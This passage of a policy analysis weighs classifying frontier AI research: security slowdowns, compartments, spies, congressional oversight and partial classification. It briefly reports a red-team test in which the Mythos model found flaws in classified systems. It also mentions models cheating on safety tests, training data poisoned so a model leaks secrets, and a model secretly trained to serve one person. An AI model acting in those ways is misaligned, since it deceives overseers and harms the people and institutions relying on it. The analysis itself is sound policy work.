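| 1 month | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 months | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average wait for a clearance is eight months, so a company that stopped work until its staff were cleared would lose its whole lead. It could avoid most of that delay by continuing its research in the open while it prepared the secure site, but spies would then have those months to steal from it.

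The values of c are assumptions, and the evidence supports a wide range. If security only cost money, the Joint Security Commission's 3 to 10 percent would suggest a small slowdown. Losing staff could slow the work much more. In the earlier example, 1,170 of 3,000 technical staff, or 39 percent, could work on the classified research after a year. If output rises with the square root of staff and computing power stays the same, the company would work at about 62 percent of its former speed. Then c would be about 0.38, and a four-month lead would last less than 11 months.

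The slowdown could also get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. If models could do a month of today's work in a day, a one-day security review would hold up a month of progress.

The four-month lead comes from Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published in May 2026. It is only a proxy for the American lead over China, because it compares models that anyone can download with closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the best downloadable models, but they may have better ones that they haven't released, and American companies also have unreleased models. If the government classified the work of only one American company, that company's closest rivals would be other American companies, which may be only weeks behind.

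The model also assumes that the rivals' pace doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, a slower leader will slow them down too, and they can't overtake the leader by imitating it.

Secrecy may slow rivals in other ways, as it did the German physicists. If it reduces their progress by a fraction r, the lead shrinks by c − r months each month. With c at 0.2 and r at 0.1, a four-month lead lasts 40 months instead of 20. If r is larger than c, the lead grows. But rivals often make the same discovery independently. Quist recounts that in the spring of 1939, within weeks of each other, groups in three countries measured how many neutrons fission releases. He also quotes a 1946 report on the American war effort, which argued that enemy scientists often discovered closely guarded techniques on their own, so that secrecy "merely slowed down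 our own production". AI companies already hide most of their best methods, so classifying those methods might not slow rivals much more.

The case for secrecy therefore depends on how soon the lead will matter. Quist also describes a 1945 committee that advised on releasing Manhattan Project research. It thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected the same policy to weaken the country disastrously in perhaps 20 years. In the basic AI example, the developer still has half its lead after ten months and none after 20 months. Secrecy makes more sense for people who expect superintelligence within a year than for those who expect a long competition.

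Theft of the weights could wipe out a four-month lead in a day, while a 20 percent slowdown would shrink it steadily to nothing over 20 months. One rough way to compare these losses is to multiply the lead's average size by how long it lasts. By that measure, the shrinking lead is worth as much as a full four-month lead that lasts ten months, so a developer should accept the slowdown if it would otherwise expect a theft within about ten months. If security also causes a three-month delay, the lead falls to one month during the delay and disappears over the next five. That is worth only as much as a full lead for two and a half months, so the developer should accept the security only if it would otherwise expect a theft within about that time.

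This comparison favors security by assuming that the measures would stop every theft and that a theft would end the lead for good. If the thief got only the weights, the developer could pull ahead again with its next model. If Harris and Harris are right that Chinese spies have penetrated every American developer, a remaining lead of several months would suggest that the spies haven't taken everything, or that China doesn't have the computing power to use what they took.

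## Would the secrets be kept, and what else would be hidden?

Slower research is worth accepting only if the secrets are kept. Limiting outgoing data offers a fair chance of keeping model weights secret, but methods are harder to protect because researchers can remember them and competitors can discover them independently.

### RAND's levels for protecting ideas

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels from model weights to methods. According to the paper, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, three years of better methods are equivalent to having about 23 times as much computing power. A thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use the stolen methods.

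RAND's earlier list of 38 attacks on weights applies to methods too, and the new report adds six. Spies can watch or listen from outside a building, hide a device inside it (as the Soviet Union did in 1945 with a carved seal it gave the US embassy in Moscow), or read a screen over someone's shoulder. They can get secrets from former employees, draw them out of current ones in friendly conversation, or contaminate training data so that a model later leaks them. The experts RAND consulted worried most about attacks that exploit people, including through unguarded talk at conferences.

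The five insight security levels (ISLs) match the same classes of attacker as the levels for weights, and each includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for ideas |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary company security, with no compartments |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers | Informal need-to-know between teams |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Compartments with codewords, separate nondisclosure agreements, monitoring of what passes between them |
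| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel rules, reports on relationships |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Separate buildings, one compartment per person, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect another team's secret training recipe. At a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, her manager gets her a summary. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrative office passes on her question, two people inside the other compartment write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a drive. Any follow-up question goes through the same process.

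RAND set the levels partly through a "gap analysis", in which 20 experts judged, yes or no, whether each kind of attacker could carry out each attack and whether defenses could stop it. RAND turned the combined answers into five-point scores and compared them to see where a level was too weak or too strong. The scores are based on expert judgment, and nobody tested them by trying to steal an idea from a working compartment. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the analysis is better evidence about what would hinder spies than about whether researchers could still do their jobs. The experts agreed that compartments and personnel security were essential. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing, which most of the experts from intelligence agencies considered necessary but some from ordinary cybersecurity did not.

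AI models could also undermine the compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest one team's secret methods to another. A company that relied on models for much of its research would want them to have access to everything its staff had learned. To keep its compartments, it would have to give each one a separate model without that full access.

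### How soon rivals find the same thing

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and said little about how it had trained it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with a paper explaining its method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been an entirely independent rediscovery.

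Just by releasing o1, OpenAI gave its rivals the valuable information that its approach worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an idea's visibility to outsiders "observability", and they cite reasoning models as an idea that is easy to notice and reverse-engineer. But a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product, and a list of failed experiments leaves none.

Other advances have taken longer to match. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took about a year to match it, though they may have lacked chips and experience as much as ideas. Outside AI, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. Three researchers in the United States published essentially the same method in 1977, and Britain didn't acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997.

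Rediscovery limits how much even perfect security can achieve. Suppose rivals would find a method on their own after an average of R months, or get it through a leak or theft after an average of S months, and that the chance of each stays the same from month to month. The developer then has the method to itself for an average of

R × S / (R + S) months.

The table assumes that leaks take an average of 12 months.

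| Average time to rediscovery | Exclusive use with leaks | Exclusive use without leaks | Gain from perfect secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 9 months | 36 months | 27 months |

If most methods are like o1's, and rivals need about four months, stopping every leak would gain the developer one month per method. Strict secrecy is useful mainly for the few ideas that nobody else would find for years, and a company can't easily identify those in advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to the developers.

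### The atomic spies

Compartmented security also has to protect secrets from people who have been cleared. Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the first test. British security officers had cleared him despite reports that he had been a communist in Germany, and the Americans relied on their judgment.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, joined Los Alamos at 18. He later said he approached the Soviets in 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A citizenship rule would have excluded Fuchs but not Hall. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could check one man's information against the other's. The FBI had identified Hall by 1951, but the government never prosecuted him, largely because the evidence came from decoded Soviet cables that it wanted to keep secret.

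Compartments limited what a third spy, David Greenglass, could reveal. As a machinist who made parts for the bomb's explosive lenses, he could supply only rough sketches and a limited explanation. Fuchs could explain the design because he had helped work it out. Compartments are weakest against people like Fuchs, since a project needs its best theorists to understand how the parts fit together.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. Finding uranium and building reactors still took most of the time before the test, and a country that stole AI methods might similarly have to wait for chips.

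Compartments make betrayal less likely because fewer people know a whole method. If each person who knows the method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving it away in a year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent for a group of 1,000 and 5 percent for a group of 50. The true chance per person is unknown, and it would rise if a foreign government targeted the 50.

The National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its controls after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of its documents in 2013. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored staff for unusual behavior. These controls make it harder to copy files in bulk, including model weights, but they wouldn't stop someone like Hall from describing an experiment from memory.

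### Did an AI model break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. If that is literally true, a company's research would be much less secure on a classified network than the proposals assume.

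There are good reasons to doubt the literal version. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, likewise describes a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, rather than an outside breach. The NSA declined to comment.

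Shashank Joshi, who reported Warner's remark in The Economist, later regretted not adding caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him as saying the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to pick a dramatic example. Nobody at the hearing could confirm his claim. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from an industry group and three research organizations.

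The official's milder account still matters, because isolation doesn't remove the flaws in a network's software and can delay the fixes. If a model can find such flaws in hours, a disloyal employee who can use it needs much less skill to reach files outside his compartment. An AI developer's isolated network would have a very capable model running on it all day, so the network's internal barriers would have to withstand the model as well as the staff.

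Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, which was the purpose of the test. But the government's dispute with Anthropic interfered with this work. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos. Taking Mythos away from defenders wouldn't necessarily stop attackers, who might use other models. The Associated Press reported that more than 100 security specialists told the government that the Mythos models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws.

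### Who else would be shut out

Secrecy rules keep out anyone without clearance and a need to know, including people whose job is to find problems. Today, an outside evaluator who discovers that a model cheats on its safety tests can often publish the result, and other companies can check their own models for the same behavior. In a classified program, the evaluator's report would go to a few officials, and safety researchers in other compartments might never see it.

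Foreign evaluators experienced some of this under the restrictions of June 2026, though the models weren't classified. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's two newest models, and allied governments, banks and companies lost theirs without warning. The article also says, without naming a source, that officials had told the American body that vets such models to stop publishing its reports.

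Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said every nation would now ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". Britain faced that question in 1946, when the US Atomic Energy Act cut its government off from most American nuclear research, even though British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb. Britain then developed its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and regained close cooperation only in 1958. An ally shut out of American AI research may also build a competing program, which would give spies another target.

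Courts may not see the evidence either. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and three widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without requiring any judge to read the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. Someone harmed by a secret AI system could find it just as hard to prove that the developers were careless.

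### Power in few hands

A government or company leader who wants to break the law usually needs many people to help, and any of them can refuse or talk. AI that does the work of thousands of analysts, programmers and officials would reduce that need. A centralized project might also give its leaders the only model of its kind, and because of the secrecy, few people could notice if someone had trained it to serve him personally.

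Private companies pose some of the same danger, because they also keep their best models internal and their executives don't answer to voters. A government project would at least have legal duties to Congress. But officials control police and armed forces, so they could do more with such a model.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work, and planners would prepare for crises, including an internal power grab.

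Staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, each time computing increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed would help against a sudden technical danger, but not against a threat from the person receiving the message.

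Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a formal dissent channel that has to resolve complaints, not merely record them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so that they can stay anonymous. In a compartment of 20 people, however, the details of a complaint may identify its author. To protect people who go further, she would relax a legal test that now requires evidence of a "substantial and specific danger". A whistleblower would only need to reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

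Some of these protections conflict with the measures against spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 upward, but at ISL4 they add surveillance of insiders, reviews of what staff publish, and documents with deliberate errors that reveal who leaked them. Surveillance that can detect an engineer meeting a foreign agent could also expose a whistleblower meeting a senator's aide.

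### Can cleared overseers do the job?

Supporters of a secret project can reply that it could be hidden from the public and still be overseen. Inspectors general and congressional staff can get clearances, and Congress already has committees that oversee intelligence and defense programs. But for the most sensitive special access programs, the Pentagon may brief only the leaders of the relevant committees, who can't discuss what they hear with most of their colleagues or with outside experts.

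The record is mixed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, asked about a huge secret plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he did. He wasn't fully briefed on the atomic bomb until April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

Later overseers had more legal power but often learned of problems late. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense told Congress that the Navy's secret A-12 aircraft was on track, but by June its builders had admitted they were badly behind schedule. The CIA started its secret interrogation program in 2002 but didn't brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until 2006. The committee later concluded, in a report of more than 6,000 pages, that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress. The CIA disputed parts of the report.

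Sometimes overseers knew about a secret program but couldn't act on what they knew. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted its surveillance powers, but he couldn't legally explain what he meant. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Snowden revealed it. Official complaint channels also have weaknesses. In 2019 an inspector general judged an intelligence employee's complaint about the president credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence still kept it from Congress for weeks.

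The best precedent for overseeing a secret AI program is probably the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee had expert staff and real influence over budgets and policy. Critics complained that it became a promoter of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

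A similar committee for AI would need inspectors who could test the models, as well as briefings. The inspectors would need computing power, staff who know how to use it, and permission to compare results from different compartments. Congress should guarantee these in the law that funds the project, because once the work is secret, most members won't know what to ask for.

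## Could only part of the work be classified?

A company that classified all its research would lose many of its foreign staff, work more slowly and have trouble selling its models. It could avoid much of this by classifying only part of the work, provided that part contains what spies most want and can function without constant help from the rest. It could choose that part in four main ways, which can be combined.

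| Division | What it closes off | Who needs clearance or vetting | What stays commercial | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By asset | Weights and a few key methods | Custodians of the weights and people who know the methods | Other research, and the models' answers | Something valuable isn't on the list |
| By stage | The newest unreleased models | Everyone who trains, tests or uses them | Released models | Too many staff need the new model |
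| By people | One small group's projects | That group | Nearly everything | The group can't share what it learns |
| By trigger | Nothing until a stated danger appears | Staff chosen in advance | Everything until then | The doors close too late |

### A few secret assets

Model weights are the natural first thing to classify, especially since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards with a little extra training, as *AI Security Priorities* notes.

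It is harder to choose which key methods to classify. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a rough test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, when they discuss what companies should publish. They think most frontier developers in the United States and China already understand the general science of AI progress, so publishing it would reveal little. Breakthroughs that foreign companies lack are more sensitive. By this test, a company would hide a new training trick but not its measurements of how models generally improve with size. But it would often have to guess what Chinese developers already know.

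OpenAI has tried to compartment a method without government help. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that it used "tents", groups of staff allowed to know about a project. People working on o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept some technology on offline computers and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. Reuters reported the project's name and general purpose two months before the release, but the training recipe stayed private.

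Anthropic focused on protecting the weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including approval by a second person for sensitive access and an early version of a cap on outgoing data. It said these controls were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

Nevo points out that Google DeepMind's published security target for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties was only RAND's second level, which isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that companies were not yet meeting the third level. These private compartments show that a company can limit access and still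 sell its products, but not that the limits would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

A short list of assets can also leave out something a spy wants. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Much of the material described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, so a compartment for weights and training methods would not have covered it. Adding that material would bring in hardware engineers and suppliers, and the compartment would no longer be small.

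The choice of which assets to protect also affects the building's security requirements. Thiergart and colleagues would apply different parts of the SCIF rules depending on whether a company wants to protect only weights and encryption keys or also its methods. Soundproofing, for example, does a lot to protect conversations but little to protect weights.

### Only the newest models

Companies already limit access to some new models before selling them widely. Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 organizations in April 2026 and expanded access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The June executive order lets developers choose such early users together with the government but sets no selection criteria.

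Classification would also close off the model inside the company. The company could still sell its older models, and only the people who trained and tested the new one would need clearances. But AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments. If all 3,000 technical staff in the earlier example needed the new model for their daily work, they would all need clearances. Uncleared staff could use an older model, but that would slow them down. If the weights were secret but the model's abilities were not, the company could also let them send questions to the new model without giving them access to its weights.

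The closed group would also become permanent. If the company started a new model every three months and kept each one secret for four months, at least one model would always be secret. The same specialists would probably move from one model to the next, and they would have to remember which of their methods were already public.

Officials could monitor unreleased models without classifying them. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

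### A cleared group inside the company

AI companies already employ some people with security clearances. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said that its cleared engineers would help the military use its models and that cleared safety researchers would be involved. Most of their colleagues can keep working on commercial products without seeing classified information.

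This arrangement suits work that depends on the government's secrets, such as testing what information about weapons a model can provide. It suits frontier research less well, because a better training method would not increase the company's revenue if it stayed inside the group. Managers might therefore prefer to keep their best researchers out of the group.

Even defensive information is hard to pass on. A cleared security chief may learn that a foreign agency is exploiting a particular flaw, while the engineers who could fix it have no clearance. Intelligence agencies sometimes deal with this by putting an unclassified summary below a "tear line" in a secret report. Engineers can then learn what to fix without learning how the exploitation was discovered.

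Other government help doesn't require company staff to have clearances. In 2025, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The June 2026 order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

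The best example of cooperation between classified and unclassified work is probably Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2024, the agency began testing what Claude knew about nuclear weapons, using its own experts in a Top Secret environment. It later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that uncleared staff could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that distinguished dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones with about 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Its engineers could do this without learning how to build a bomb, but they needed only a short list from the classified side, whereas researchers developing a model need much more from each other.

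### Closing the doors when a danger appears

The fourth design postpones secrecy until a model becomes dangerous enough to justify it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore aim to activate SL5 within six months, though IST, the institute that hosts their task force, gives the goal as three to six months.

Anthropic took this approach on a small scale in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on controls it had been preparing. Those controls were much easier to prepare than SL5.

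Six months is enough only if the slow parts are already finished.

| Preparation | Time needed | Can it wait for the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing access and lowering data caps | Probably days or weeks | Yes |
| Installing a model on a classified computer | Up to seven months, judging by o3 at Los Alamos | Only if staff have practiced |
| Top Secret clearances | 243 days on average | No |
| A large secure data center | Nearly two years or more | No |
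| Chips with the required protections | Years | No |

A company that starts with private vetting can avoid the clearance delay, but it needs trained investigators and rules for handling doubtful cases. It can't set these up well during an emergency. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains and facilities would also take years.

The time needed to close the doors determines how early the trigger has to be. Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months and closing takes T months. The company then has to act when the model reaches

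danger level ÷ 2^(T/d).

Fist and colleagues say that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every five months. Suppose this refers to the length of task a model can complete, and the danger begins when models can complete hacking tasks that take a specialist 100 hours. A company that needs six months to prepare must then start when models can complete tasks of about 44 hours, and one that needs three months can wait until 66 hours. A company that still has to build a data center, which takes two years, must start at less than four hours. A trigger that early is hardly different from starting now, so a company can't sensibly wait for one before starting on the buildings and chips.

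Some companies have promised to tighten security in ways other than classification if their models become dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that planned to restrict internal access to training systems, code and weights "if and when" its models showed dangerous abilities. The evaluation gave the developer zero for quantitative security thresholds. Such a promise leaves it unclear what would trigger the restrictions and how much time there would be to prepare them.

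The government's thresholds are also hard to plan around, because its benchmarking is classified and the access framework Conner discussed was still unpublished in October. Officials may have good reasons to hide details of the hacking tests, but most of a company's staff can't prepare for a threshold they aren't allowed to know. The sudden 18-day outage Rasser described shows what can happen when the government cuts off access before a company has a way to sort its users.

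Preparation is also expensive. On the assumptions in the earlier refit example, an idle gigawatt of secure computing would waste about $7.6 billion a year. The company would therefore want to use the site for ordinary work until the trigger, but then uncleared staff and suppliers could plant devices in it. The company would have to guard and inspect the site from the start, or search it thoroughly before moving in a secret model. Nevo's small pilot sites avoid some of this waste because they can run sensitive government work until an emergency.

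Rivals could infer from the closure itself that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this probably meant the Allies were working on a bomb. If hundreds of AI researchers suddenly stopped attending conferences, Chinese intelligence could draw a similar conclusion. A company could partly disguise the change by introducing travel rules and publication reviews gradually.

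Someone also has to decide to restrict access to the work. The company would lose sales by doing so, while officials might act for political reasons or hesitate to damage a large employer. Both would probably act faster if they had agreed in advance on a specific test for when to restrict access, and had practiced by restricting one model for a week.

### What crosses the boundary

People, code and ideas would cross the boundary every day in all four designs. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 technical staff work inside a compartment and each person regularly talks to ten colleagues. If those colleagues were spread evenly through the company, nine of each insider's ten contacts would be outside. The company could reduce that number by moving whole teams inside, but the teams that build a model depend on one another. A smaller compartment is easier to staff, but its members have more colleagues outside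 it to keep secrets from.

Subjects also mix in practice. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that, according to prosecutors in the OpenAI recording case, staff discussed dealings with the government in the same conference room as research and product plans. Compartmenting would require separate rooms for these discussions, but executives have to consider all three subjects together when they decide what to build.

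Commercial nuclear power plants are a good precedent for controlling who enters. Private companies run them, but federal rules require workers to pass an FBI criminal records check and a psychological assessment before they get unescorted access, and supervisors to keep observing them while they have it. Workers don't have to be citizens. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for giving AI companies similar screening powers. Such screening would also fit Just Security's advice to vet people according to their access.

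The system isn't perfect. In 2010 Yemen arrested a suspected al-Qaeda member, an American who had passed the checks and worked at several American plants. Officials reported no sign that he had harmed the plants.

Federal law also protects details of the plants' security as "Safeguards Information". This information is unclassified, but only people with a background check and a need to know may see it, and disclosing it can bring penalties. Congress could create a similar category for a few AI methods. This would give a company's secrets more legal protection without excluding every non-citizen.

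A secret AI group could send out specifications for ordinary software and have outside programmers write the code. Companies that copied the basic software of IBM's personal computer in the early 1980s developed a similar method, called a clean room. One team studied IBM's code and described what it did, and a second team, which had never seen the code, wrote a replacement from the description. Lawyers could inspect everything that passed between the teams. Sending out specifications wouldn't work for a training method if the specification itself revealed the idea.

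During the Second World War, British codebreakers shared their results, the contents of German messages, with commanders while hiding how they had obtained them. The British sometimes flew a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy before attacking, so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. Germany never worked out the extent of the codebreaking, although a Soviet spy at Bletchley Park passed some of the decoded messages to Moscow.

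These boundaries worked because the people outside them needed only access to a plant, a description or a result. Scientists doing unclassified research at the weapons laboratories can usually continue without the weapons designers' latest findings, but AI researchers often need to know why a result occurred to design the next experiment. An AI company would have to classify a part of its work that can be kept separate from the rest, and model weights are much easier to separate than new ideas.
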